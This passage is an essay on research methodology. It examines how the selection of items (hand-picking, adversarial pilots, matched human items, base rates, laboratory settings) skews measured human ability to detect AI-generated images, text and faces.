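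The imaginary prompt from earlier shows how large this effect might be. Suppose a researcher takes unpicked images with catch rates spread evenly from 50% to 95%, sorts them into the same bands and compares each band with the prompt's average of 72.5%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the catch rate is for the new versions than for the originals.

| Catch rate of the original image | Gap that Kamali and colleagues measured | Gap from sorting alone |
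|---|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 | – |
| 50–60% | 23 | 17.5 |
| 60–70% | 11 | 7.5 |
| 70–80% | 8 | −2.5 |
| Over 80% | 4 | −15 |

The right-hand column is exaggerated because it is calculated as if all the images came from one prompt. In practice prompts differ, and an image that people catch easily often comes from a prompt whose other images are also easy. But sorting alone would produce both positive and negative gaps, and the measured gaps are positive in every band. Picking explains why they are all positive, while much of the decline from 31 to 4 probably comes from sorting.

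The average image in the main study had a catch rate of 76%, which puts it in the band with a gap of 8 points. For a typical image in this collection, 8 points is therefore a better guess at the effect of picking than 31.

#### Picking compared with other choices

In this study, hand-picking the images affected detection about as much as viewing time did, and more than the choice between the three generators did. People caught 72% of the AI-made images when they saw them for one second and 82% when they had 20 seconds. On hand-picked portraits, they caught 76% of the images from Midjourney, 74% from Stable Diffusion and 73% from Firefly.

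Hand-picking may even have changed the order of the generators. The average gap between picked and unpicked images was 7.8 points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly. Midjourney's hand-picked portraits were the easiest to spot, but because its gap was the smallest, its unpicked images could well be the hardest to spot. The study had too few prompts to confirm this, with only 39 spread over three generators. Anyone who ranks generators by their best images can't assume that the ranking holds for ordinary ones.

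Even the new images involved some human selection. Kamali and colleagues had refined their prompts step by step, adding details of clothing, setting and camera until the results looked realistic. They reused these prompts in the second phase, so the experiment measures the effect of choosing among outputs but not of improving the prompt. Images from a first attempt at a prompt would probably be even easier to detect.

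Prompts affected catch rates. The rates for the original images and the average rates for their new versions correlated at .53. A prompt for a portrait of a blond American faculty member repeatedly produced convincing images, while a prompt for a Persian astronaut with her husband and two toddlers repeatedly produced obvious ones. A test built only from simple portrait prompts is therefore harder than one with a wider range of scenes, even if the researcher draws the outputs at random.

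### ChatGPT poems taken as they came

In a 2024 experiment on poetry, Porter and Machery avoided hand-picking outputs and reported their exact procedure. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 to write a short poem in the style of each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five it wrote for each, without giving it feedback or further instructions. Each of 1,634 participants then read ten poems, five by one of the poets and five by ChatGPT in that poet's style.

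Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They were more likely to attribute ChatGPT's poems to a human than poems that a human had written. People can therefore score low even when no one has hand-picked the poems. Köbis and Mossink's participants beat chance on unpicked poems, but they judged the poems in pairs, and the poems came from a much older model, so the two experiments don't conflict.

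A fixed rule such as "the first five" is about as good as a random draw if each poem comes from a fresh conversation. Within a single conversation, the chatbot may make each new poem different from the earlier ones. A fixed rule also makes the result more convincing, since nobody can blame the low score on cherry-picked poems.

Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, attacked the study on other grounds in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, because he thinks the AI poems are bad. Marcus, in *On hype and the unbearable banality*, quotes Davis's verdict that they resemble the work of "a supremely untalented poet" who knew the originals only from a one-sentence summary. When news reports called the poems indistinguishable from Shakespeare's, Marcus asked "by whom?" Lit Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* also raises doubts about the website that supplied the human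 poems.

Davis has a good argument against taking the result as proof that ChatGPT writes well, but it doesn't undermine the finding that these readers couldn't tell the poems apart. Nine in ten of them read poetry a few times a year at most. Porter and Machery's explanation is that such readers prefer simple, direct poems and expect AI poems to be worse, so they take a poem they like for a human one. They may also mistake the difficulty of a human poem for a machine's incoherence. Bad AI poems could therefore easily pass as human.

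If that explanation is right, hand-picking could raise the catch rate. Someone with Davis's taste would choose more complex AI poems with fewer clichés, and inexperienced readers might be more likely to call those machine-made. Hand-picking lowers the catch rate only to the extent that the picker and the participants agree on what makes an item convincing.

### When hand-picked items are the right ones

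A forger who needs one fake photograph will generate many and use the best, so a study of such forgeries should do the same. Pavão defended curation on this ground, and Kreps and colleagues relied on the same reasoning about a malicious actor.

Researchers should then hand-pick outputs as much as the forger would. Someone who fabricates a single picture of a politician can spend a day on it, but someone who floods a website with thousands of stories can't read them all. For the second case, a random draw with some automatic cleaning, as in Kreps and colleagues' unpicked experiment, is more realistic. Kamali and colleagues similarly call human curation a bottleneck for producing fake images at scale.

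For studies of how people oversee an AI assistant's everyday output, a random draw from the record is the right choice. A programmer who asks for a code review usually gets one review, not the most convincing of a dozen. Researchers will probably underestimate how often programmers notice mistakes if they choose only polished reviews, and will overestimate it if they choose reviews with clear mistakes because these make good examples.

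Selection does belong in the study, though, when it is part of how the product works. For example, an AI product may generate several answers and show only the one that a scoring program ranks highest. Researchers should then draw from the answers that users see, not from all the answers the model wrote.

Users also select outputs, by rejecting those in which they notice a problem. Suppose an assistant's work contains 50 easy faults and 50 hard ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the easy faults and 30% of the hard ones, as in the earlier examples. A reviewer who sees the raw outputs will catch 60 of the 100 faults. If the user checks the outputs first, with the same catch rates, and rejects whatever looks wrong, 5 easy faults and 35 hard ones remain. A second reviewer with the same ability will catch 15 of these 40, or 37.5%. A study that used raw outputs would wrongly put the second reviewer's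 catch rate at 60%. Researchers therefore have to draw their items from the stage at which the person they are studying would see them.

When researchers hand-pick outputs, readers need to know how many they generated for each one they kept, who chose, and by what criteria. Researchers can also measure the effect of picking with little extra work. A team that generates 12 images per prompt and keeps the best can also draw one of the 12 at random and show it to a second group of participants. The team then has one catch rate for the images a careful forger would use and another for those of someone who posts the first result.

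## Choosing difficult items on purpose

Someone who hand-picks convincing outputs is guessing which ones will fool people. Researchers can test that guess with a pilot, a small trial before the main study. In the basic form of adversarial selection, they show a large pool of items to a few pilot raters, keep the items those raters get wrong, and test them on new people. Testing on new people is essential because the items were chosen for the pilot raters' mistakes, so those raters' answers can't be used to measure how hard the items are.

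### What a pilot does to the catch rate

Suppose people detect half of a generator's images 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so the average detection rate is 70%. Researchers show every image to three pilot raters and keep only those that all three miss. They keep an easy image with probability 0.1³ = 0.001 and a hard one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. From a pool of 1,000 images, they keep about 63, and nearly all of them are hard.

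The pilot raters' catch rate on the remaining images is 0%, because the researchers removed every image that any pilot rater caught. New raters will catch about 50% of the remaining images. Both rates are lower than the 70% catch rate for the generator's output as a whole.

In general, if h is the chance that a person catches a given image and k pilot raters must all miss it, then

new raters' catch rate = average of h(1 − h)ᵏ ÷ average of (1 − h)ᵏ

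where both averages run over the whole pool.

| Pilot raters who must all miss the image | Share of images kept | Pilot catch rate | New raters' catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 100% | – | 70% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 13% | 0% | 51.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 0% | 50.3% |

The jump from 0% to 50% is an example of *regression to the mean*. An extreme score usually reflects both a lasting cause and luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. Here the lasting cause is the image's difficulty, and the luck is that all three pilot raters happened to miss it. If people caught every image in the pool 70% of the time, three raters would still all miss about 27 in 1,000. A researcher who trusted the pilot would believe these 27 were undetectable, but new raters would catch about 70% of them.

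The same problem occurs in real data. In Pavão's experiment, participants scored 26% on the most deceptive picture. They completed 233 sessions of 20 pictures drawn from a set of 120, so each picture received only about 39 answers. If all 120 had been equally hard, luck alone would have spread their scores from roughly 33% to 75%. The actual range, 26% to 87%, is wider, so some pictures were harder than others. But a new group would probably score higher than 26% on the most deceptive picture.

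New raters remove the luck, but their results don't show how often people would catch the 937 images that the researchers discarded. Researchers can recover the catch rate for the whole population of images by also testing a random sample of the discarded ones. In the example, people would catch 71.3% of those, and weighting the two groups by size gives 0.063 × 50.3 + 0.937 × 71.3 = 70%.

### Difficult for people, for a model or for a defender

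A pilot with human raters finds items that people fail on. Question sets written to defeat non-experts do much the same.

Many test sets instead contain items that a model fails on. Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard questions for testing AI models, were instructed to discard any question with an exact-match answer if a model had got it right. Such questions can supply the faulty AI answers that an oversight study needs, but some of the errors may be easy for a person to see, such as a miscount of five apples.

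An opponent chooses differently again, because each item has to serve the opponent's purpose. Someone forging invoices has to put their own account number on them, even if it looks suspicious, because an invoice that pays someone else is useless to them. A set of items chosen because people failed on them therefore imitates an opponent's choices only if the items would also serve that purpose. Opponents also rarely have pilot data, although Kamali and colleagues' regenerated images suggest that choosing by eye works nearly as well.

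### Portraits and faces

Pavão calls the 120 images "difficult cases" in the abstract, but chose the AI-made ones by eye, without a pilot showing that they were difficult. Pavão picked the photographs at random from entries in a public dataset whose descriptions began with "a man" or "a woman", leaving out obvious celebrities and poor-quality pictures. Pavão then used those descriptions as prompts for the AI-made images, so that the two halves of the set would show similar scenes.

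The stated goal was to measure performance on the hardest cases, and 54% accuracy is a fair measure of that. But the conclusion in the same abstract is that people struggle "even on relatively simple portrait images". The portraits may have been simple in subject, but Pavão had selected them to be hard to detect.

When studies reuse the same items, the effects of selection can build up from one study to the next. One widely reused collection of faces comes from *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), which used 400 faces made by StyleGAN2 and 400 real faces that matched them in age, race, gender and overall appearance. Nightingale and Farid chose the AI-made faces for diversity and did not pilot them for difficulty. When asked to tell real faces from AI-made ones, 315 participants were right 48.2% of the time, and another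 219, who received training and feedback, were right 59.0% of the time.

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, split the untrained group's answers by the race of the face. Participants judged 69.5% of the White AI-made faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the real White faces. For the other faces, the rates were nearly the same, at 50.5% for AI-made faces and 51.3% for real ones.

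Miller and colleagues then showed only the White faces, 100 AI-made and 100 real, to 124 new participants. This is adversarial selection followed by the essential retest on new people, although they selected a whole category instead of individual faces. Each category's earlier score averaged many faces and hundreds of people, so chance could distort it only slightly. The new participants judged 65.9% of the AI-made faces to be human, slightly fewer than before. Regression to the mean could explain this small drop, but so could the change in participants, because Miller and colleagues recruited only White Americans for the retest.

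In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used a newer generator, StyleGAN3. They selected 80 AI-made faces without hats, glasses or other people in the picture. Three quarters of the faces were White.

| AI-made faces | Share of White faces | Catch rate without training |
|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, all faces | 25% | about 45% |
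| The same answers, White faces only | 100% | 30.5% |
| Miller and colleagues, new participants | 100% | 34.1% |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary participants | 75% | 30–31% |

The titles don't show these differences. The full title of Miller and colleagues' paper refers to "AI faces" in general, but their abstract makes clear that the effect is restricted, and it was absent for the non-White faces in the data they reanalysed.

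None of these sets is raw output. The AI-made faces that Miller and colleagues reused had been screened for obvious rendering errors, such as an extra face in the background. They defend this screening because people who use AI-made faces online do it too. But they also criticise an earlier study for using faces that its researchers had preselected as particularly realistic, which biased it towards finding that AI-made faces pass as human. The two kinds of screening differ in degree, since almost any user would remove broken images, while a careful deceiver would keep only the most realistic ones.

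Other researchers have selected easier faces from the same collection. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* selected from faces that earlier participants had classified correctly 64% to 84% of the time. Only 156 of the 800 faces qualified, 54 of them AI-made. White faces made up a quarter of the original set, but filtering by difficulty left only one among the 40 AI-made faces used in the study. *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions* kept the 294 AI-made and 294 real faces that earlier participants had identified most accurately.

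Both experiments tested how people rely on an AI's advice, so neither needed a typical sample of faces. The choice of faces becomes a problem only if someone compares the participants' unaided accuracy with the original 48.2%. These experiments are also subject to regression to the mean. Faces that averaged about 72% in the earlier data will probably score a little lower with new participants, because some of them qualified by luck.

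### The dispute over adversarial test sets

Researchers who test language models argued about adversarial selection before it became an issue for studies of human oversight. By 2021, models scored at or above human level on popular tests of language understanding, but experts could still easily find simple cases where they failed. Some researchers responded by building tests from examples that a current model gets wrong, either by filtering an existing collection or by asking people to write examples that fool the model.

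Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accepted that the old tests were failing but called examples of model failure "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful new test. They objected that filtering removes whatever the chosen model already does well, even when those skills are part of the task. It can also make a new model look better than the old one when both make equally many mistakes but on different examples, because the filter has removed the examples that only the new model gets wrong.

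The same can happen to people. Two groups of reviewers might each catch 70% of the faults in a pool with equal numbers of security and calculation faults. The first group catches 90% of the security faults and 50% of the calculation faults, and the second group does the reverse. If researchers keep only the faults that three pilot raters from the first group all miss, almost all the remaining faults will be calculation faults. New reviewers from the first group will catch about 50% of these, and reviewers from the second group about 90%. The study would report a 40-point difference between two groups that perform equally well on the full pool.

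Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested these worries with 18 language models and four existing test sets. Bowman was also an author of this paper, so the two sources are not independent. Their filter, adapted from a method called AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the examples, removes the test examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few examples drop out.

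The filtered sets were harder. On one set, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%.

The order of the models changed with the choice of filtering model, partly because all the scores lay within about ten points of each other, so a few answers could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues also found a bias against the model used as the filter. A tested model with the same base as the filtering model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Tests that people had written to fool a particular model showed signs of the same bias, though Phang and colleagues had few such tests to examine.

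#### Filters also collect mistakes in the answer key

For two of the test sets, Phang and colleagues had five people's labels for each example. Those people disagreed most on the examples that survived filtering, and the disagreement was greater when the filtering model was stronger. Some of these examples may have been difficult, but others may have been ambiguous or mislabelled. As an example of honest disagreement, Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American English speakers would say it doesn't, but some officials have argued that it does.

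Keeping only the questions a model fails raises the share with wrong answer keys, because the grader marks the model wrong when it answers those questions correctly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong stored answer, and a model answers 90% of the others correctly. The filter keeps 98 sound questions and all 20 flawed ones, so the share of flawed questions rises from 2% to 17%.

That made-up figure is close to a real one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, in which 16 reference answers were wrong or made no physical sense. The 99 were not a random sample of the exam, and its submission process may have let in flawed questions for other reasons. For instance, reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

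In an oversight study, the equivalent is a sound output that the researchers mislabeled as faulty. Reviewers correctly accept it, the pilot counts this as a miss, and the item goes into the hard set. An independent expert should therefore check the items that pass the filter, even if someone has already checked the whole pool.

### Easy for people, hard for models

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, chose questions that are simple for people but that a model had answered incorrectly, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. To qualify, a question had to be answered incorrectly at least once in 20 attempts, four by each of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. This requirement is easy to meet, since a question that every model gets wrong 2% of the time would still qualify about one time in three.

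Kelly and colleagues wrote four variants of each question and kept only variants that some model had also failed. Four people then tried each original question, and the researchers dropped it unless at least three succeeded. An audit for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar problems removed 115 of the remaining 251 groups of questions, leaving 136 groups of four, or 544 questions.

Kelly and colleagues largely avoided one of the mistakes that Phang and colleagues warned about. They tested 18 models, none of which they had used to screen new questions and variants. Sixteen of the 18 came out after they had finished collecting questions. This is close to using new raters, but not quite the same, because answers from tested models also influenced the audit and the choice of which one variant to drop from each group. The best five models answered about 97% of the questions correctly on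 a single try. When they had to get all four questions in a group right four times each, their average fell to 85.8%.

The ranking is less secure because the panel that filtered the variants had three Google models, three Anthropic models and one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam contains more traps for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. OpenAI's models took first, second and fourth place. They may be better, but the selection could have widened their lead.

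Selection also biases the human score. People answered 80.3% of the original questions correctly and 90.8% of those in the final exam, but the same answers were used to choose the final questions and to compute the score. Even if all the questions had been equally hard, keeping those that at least three of four people solved would have raised the score to about 88% by luck. Some questions were harder than others, and a rough model fitted to the published counts suggests that new people would score about 85% on the final questions.

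#### Why model failures are a poor guide to human difficulty

The people and the models did worst on different kinds of questions. Before filtering, people were most accurate on questions about images (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%). The models were most accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (98%) and least accurate on images (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−.64).

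The negative correlation may not hold for questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues wrote all of these questions to be easy for people and to make models fail. But it shows that researchers can't assume that questions models fail will be hard for people. In this set, keeping only the categories in which the models did worst would raise people's scores.

Kelly and colleagues describe their exam as a test of blind spots, not a uniform sample of everyday questions. An error rate of 3% on these questions therefore does not estimate how often the same models fail in ordinary use, but it shows that recent models still fail on some questions that most people find easy. A random sample of everyday requests might take far longer to reveal these failures.

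### When a hard set gives a lower bound

A hard set is good for showing that a failure is possible. If reviewers repeatedly miss a certain kind of dangerous fault, their organisation has a problem, even if that fault is currently rare. Hard items also matter when someone can choose them deliberately. If reviewers catch half of the hard items, an attacker who makes five independent attempts will succeed at least once 97% of the time, unless being caught once ends the attempts.

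The score on a hard set can serve as a lower bound on people's average catch rate for everyday outputs. In the pilot example, new raters caught about 50% of the selected images, below the true average of 70%. This requires that the items come from the target population and that the filter made them harder for the people whose performance is in question. The bound also assumes that people in real use are as attentive and as ready to flag an item as the participants were. Sampling error can push a small study's score above the true average, so the bottom of the score's confidence interval is a more cautious bound.

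By this standard, the 34% catch rate in Miller and colleagues' experiment is a reasonable lower bound for the whole collection of StyleGAN2 faces, of which people caught about 45%. It is not a lower bound for other generators. Gray and colleagues' ordinary participants caught only 30% or 31% of StyleGAN3 faces, even though fewer of those faces were White. Pavão's 51.8% may be a lower bound for unselected Midjourney portraits made from the same prompts, but not for portraits from a later version.

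A score on items selected because models fail them is not a lower bound on how well people would do on typical items, because the selected items may be easier for people. A score is also not a lower bound if it comes from the same people whose answers decided which items stayed, and the researchers kept the items those people got right. The 90.8% in *Humanity's First Exam* is too high for that reason. Wrong answer keys usually make scores too low in an oversight study. If reviewers lose points for accepting sound outputs, their score is still a valid lower bound, but it is lower than it needs to be.

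The catch rate on a deliberately hard set is an upper bound on the worst-case rate. If people catch 50% of a hard set, they catch at most about 50% of the worst items in the population, because a longer search might find harder ones. That 50% is a safe lower bound on the average catch rate, but a safety case that has to withstand a determined opponent can't assume people will catch that many.

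## Choosing the human-made items, the mix and the setting

A detection study also needs items that people made, and the score depends on them as much as on the AI-made ones. When a test contains equal numbers of both,

accuracy = ½ × (catch rate + 100% − false-alarm rate)

A ten-point rise in the false alarm rate therefore lowers accuracy as much as a ten-point drop in the catch rate. Suppose people catch 70% of a model's short stories. If the human stories come from an edited magazine and people wrongly flag 20% of them, accuracy is 75%. If the human stories come from an internet forum instead and people flag 45% of them, accuracy is 62.5%, and d′ falls from about 1.4 to about 0.65, although the model's stories are the same.

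In an oversight study, the choice of correct outputs matters in the same way. Reviewers will probably raise more false alarms over correct code in an unusual style than over correct code that looks like a textbook example.

### Stories from Reddit, news from local papers

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 people in the United States to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts. Each reader saw only one kind of text and output from only one model, either GPT-2 or its successor GPT-3.

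The human-written stories were a random 50 of the 255 stories beginning with "Once upon a time" in a Reddit collection, and nobody had filtered them for quality. The human-written news came from 15 newspapers, and the recipes from a collection of over two million scraped from the web. Clark and colleagues call the stories the noisiest of the three human sets.

| Texts | Accuracy with GPT-2 | Accuracy with GPT-3 | GPT-3 texts flagged | Human texts flagged alongside GPT-3's |
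|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% | 36% | about 40% |
| Local news | 57% | 51% | 37% | about 33% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% | 34% | about 34% |

The last column is calculated from the other published figures. Readers flagged the Reddit stories slightly more often than GPT-3's stories, as one would expect if rough forum writing looked machine-made to them. This is weak evidence, because the gap between the stories and the other human texts is only six or seven points, on about 325 judgements of each kind, and could be due to chance. Clark and colleagues also did not compare rough human stories with polished ones.

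Readers' explanations make the idea more plausible. Of 150 sampled explanations, 45 mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation, more than any other feature. One reader wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer [sic] and messes up." Someone who believes that will mistake a careless human story for a machine's, so weak human items lower accuracy among readers who expect machines to write badly. But other readers treated the same kind of mistake as a sign of a human author, and people used to today's fluent chatbots may well agree. Weak human items can raise accuracy among readers who expect machines to write well.

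How human the human items seem may also depend on the AI items beside them. Readers flagged only about a third of the same Reddit stories as machine-written when the AI stories came from GPT-2. GPT-2's stories were clumsier, which may have made the Reddit stories look more human, but the difference could also be due to chance.

In a further experiment, Clark and colleagues gave new readers three practice texts with the right answers and explanations. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, but none of these gains was statistically significant by itself. Clark and colleagues suggest that the practice helped readers drop the idea that machines can't be creative. It could also have shown them what the human stories were like.

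### What matching removes

If the human-made and AI-made items differ in ways unrelated to authorship, participants can score well by noticing those differences. For example, if every AI-made picture in a test is square and every photograph is oblong, a participant can soon get everything right without looking for signs of AI. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) therefore recommends using real images that resemble the fakes as closely as possible.

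Clark and colleagues matched their texts on length by using only texts of at least 100 words and cutting each one at the end of the next sentence. This stopped readers from using length as a cue, but it also removed the endings. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had particular trouble with the structure of news articles, and sometimes started a new headline without finishing the article they were writing. Readers could notice this in a full article but often not in the first hundred words, so cutting the texts probably made the models' writing harder to detect.

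They matched topics more closely for some texts than for others. The models received a real title and ingredient list for recipes, a real headline and first sentence for news, and only the words "Once upon a time" for stories. Each prompt also contained three complete human-written examples. Readers detected GPT-2 most often in the stories and least often in the recipes, perhaps because a model given no subject has more chances to go wrong. But GPT-3's results don't follow this order, and stories differ from recipes in many other ways.

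Matching on quality can remove a cue that people rely on in real life. Suppose 60% of students' own essays contain a spelling mistake, but only 5% of a chatbot's essays do. A teacher who flags every essay without a mistake will catch 95% of the chatbot's essays and wrongly flag 40% of the students', which gives 77.5% accuracy on an even mix. If researchers correct all the spelling first, a teacher using the same rule will flag every essay, and accuracy will drop to 50%.

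Researchers should therefore match items to remove differences that they introduced themselves, such as the shape of the pictures, because these differences overstate people's accuracy. They should keep differences that exist where people will make the judgement, because removing them understates it. To distinguish the two kinds, researchers need to define a target population for the human-made items too. Unfiltered Reddit stories are the right comparison for a study of Reddit's moderators, but not for a study of magazine editors.

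### How many of the items are AI-made

Most detection studies use an even mix of human-made and AI-made items. *Human vs. AI* (2024), for instance, describes earlier image studies with around 50 real and 50 AI-made pictures. An even mix is efficient because it provides as many judgements for the catch rate as for the false-alarm rate, but it can mislead readers about how far to trust a person's flags.

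Suppose people catch 80% of AI-made items and wrongly flag 10% of human-made ones. In a test with 500 of each, they flag 400 AI-made items and 50 human-made ones, so 400 of 450 flags, or 89%, are right. If only 10 of 1,000 items are AI-made, the same people flag 8 of those and 99 of the 990 human-made items. Now only 8 of 107 flags, or 7.5%, are right. In general, with a base rate of p,

share of flags that are right = p × catch rate ÷ [p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

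| Base rate | Flags that are right | Accuracy | Accuracy of someone who never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 85% | 50% |
| 25% | 73% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 10% | 47% | 89% | 90% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 89.9% | 99% |

Accuracy rises slightly while the flags become nearly worthless. At a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8% for half the flags to be right.

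Even good detectors have this problem. The participants in Kim and Kim's portrait experiment caught 85% of the AI-made portraits and wrongly flagged 14% of the photographs. If one portrait in a hundred were AI-made, only about 6% of the portraits they flagged would be AI-made. In a school where few students use a chatbot, a teacher with the same rates would mostly accuse innocent students.

### When the items to be caught are rare

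People may behave differently at different base rates, although the table assumes they don't. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching for a target in an image miss it more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

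The effect may be even stronger at very low rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common targets were different objects, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

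Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say that one was present (a higher c), but their sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. If c rises by 0.5 for the people in the worked example, their catch rate falls from 80% to 63%, so they miss nearly twice as many AI-made items. Their false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 4%. At a base rate of 1%, about 15% of their flags would then be right instead of 7.5%.

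An even mix would therefore overestimate both the catch rate for rare items and the false-alarm rate. The size of the bias is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no effect in a search for lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

The shift was also larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback, the effect reverses. As one category becomes rarer, people start to include items in it that they would previously have left out.

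Detection studies often resemble these sorting tasks, since participants judge items one by one and may never learn whether they were right. If AI-made items became rare in such a study, people might flag more of the human-made ones instead of missing more of the AI-made ones. Finding a bug in a long program is more like a visual search, and programmers get feedback when a missed bug later causes trouble, so the usual low-prevalence effect is more likely there. Both predictions are extrapolations, because the meta-analysis covers searches of medical scans, luggage, objects, shapes and letters, not judgements of AI outputs.

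Boredom may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. A reviewer who has approved sound outputs all morning has more opportunity to lose focus than a participant in a short test full of errors.

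### The laboratory effect

In breast-cancer screening, test results can be checked against real work, because the same radiologists can read the same mammograms in both settings. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer.

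| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At work, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | +0.2 |
| In the test, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers at work, and all six readers found seven of those 15 in the test. The change in c is the shift towards caution that the low-prevalence effect predicts. The d′ values, calculated here from the published rates, also suggest that the radiologists discriminated less well at work, though with only 50 cancers that difference could be chance. If it is real, something other than rarity contributed, such as interruptions or a heavier workload. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their two settings differed in more than the share of cancers.

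*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) found a difference in the opposite direction. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in the laboratory that they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average they had performed better in the clinic, and they had also differed less from one another there.

In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) suggest that some earlier comparisons favoured the clinic because radiologists there sometimes had extra images or help from a computer program that the test lacked. When Soh and colleagues gave five experts the same information in both settings, their test results agreed reasonably well with their clinical decisions and were, if anything, slightly better. Agreement was a little lower among five other experts, who took the test without the patients' earlier mammograms.

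Part of that improvement may be regression to the mean. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each expert ten cancers the expert had caught in the clinic and ten the expert had missed. This fixed the clinical catch rate at about 50%, whatever the expert's ability. A third group of five experts caught a median of 70% of the cancers in one of these sets, so the original readers would probably do better the second time in any setting.

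Laboratory results therefore can't all be corrected in the same way. Frequent errors in a test tend to make reviewers look better than they are at work, while withholding information they normally use tends to make them look worse. A study of code review may have both biases if errors are common in its samples and reviewers can't run the code or see the rest of the project.

### Browsing, time limits and missing context

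Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tried to imitate a social media feed. Their 1,276 participants scrolled through images, audio clips and videos and said which contained AI-made content. The researchers set no time limit but asked participants to go at their usual browsing speed, and reminded them a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. They gave no feedback and did not reveal how many items were AI-made.

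Participants were right 51.2% of the time. They caught 38.8% of the items with AI-made content and wrongly flagged 35.4% of the authentic ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.1. These figures imply that about 52% of the items contained AI-made content. If the share had been 5%, the same two rates would have given an accuracy of 63%, though participants would have been no better at telling the items apart. It is fair to compare their sensitivity to a coin toss, but the 51% accuracy also depends on the mix of items.

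Studies of audio and video have usually found higher accuracy than this. Cooke and colleagues think the feed-like conditions explain the difference. They could be right, but they did not show the same items to another group under calmer conditions, so their clips may have been harder than those in other studies.

There is better evidence that viewing time matters. Kamali and colleagues found that people caught ten percentage points more of the AI-made images when they had 20 seconds instead of one second. Cooke and colleagues cite video experiments by Josephs and others in which short viewing times and divided attention made detection worse. A study that gives people unlimited time will therefore overestimate how well they detect AI content while scrolling, and one with a strict limit will underestimate what a careful editor can do.

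Removing part of an item can make it harder to judge. Cooke and colleagues showed 30 videos with sound to one group and without sound to another. Accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without, but the scores are not strictly comparable because participants chose between four answers for videos with sound and two for silent ones. Lower accuracy without sound still makes sense, since a fake voice or badly matched lips can reveal a fake.

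The imitation feed also lacked captions, comments, like counts and any way to check a source. Leaving these out could bias the result in either direction, because a comment identifying a picture as AI-generated would help people, while a familiar name above a fake picture might persuade them that it is real. Researchers who want to measure what people can see in the picture alone have good reason to leave out such context, but their result then applies to pictures shown without it.

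### Being told to look

In most detection studies, participants can tell from the question that some items may be AI-made, which readers outside a study often don't know. Kober and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this knowledge using text conversations in which the partner was either an AI chatbot or a human experimenter. According to Ramos's summary, accuracy was 85% for women who knew beforehand that they might be talking to an AI and 52% for women who did not.

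The experiment had only 21 participants, so the true gap could be much smaller than 33 points, or larger. Ramos's 95% intervals, calculated from the number of people in each study, run from about 64% to 95% for the warned condition and from about 32% to 71% for the unwarned one.

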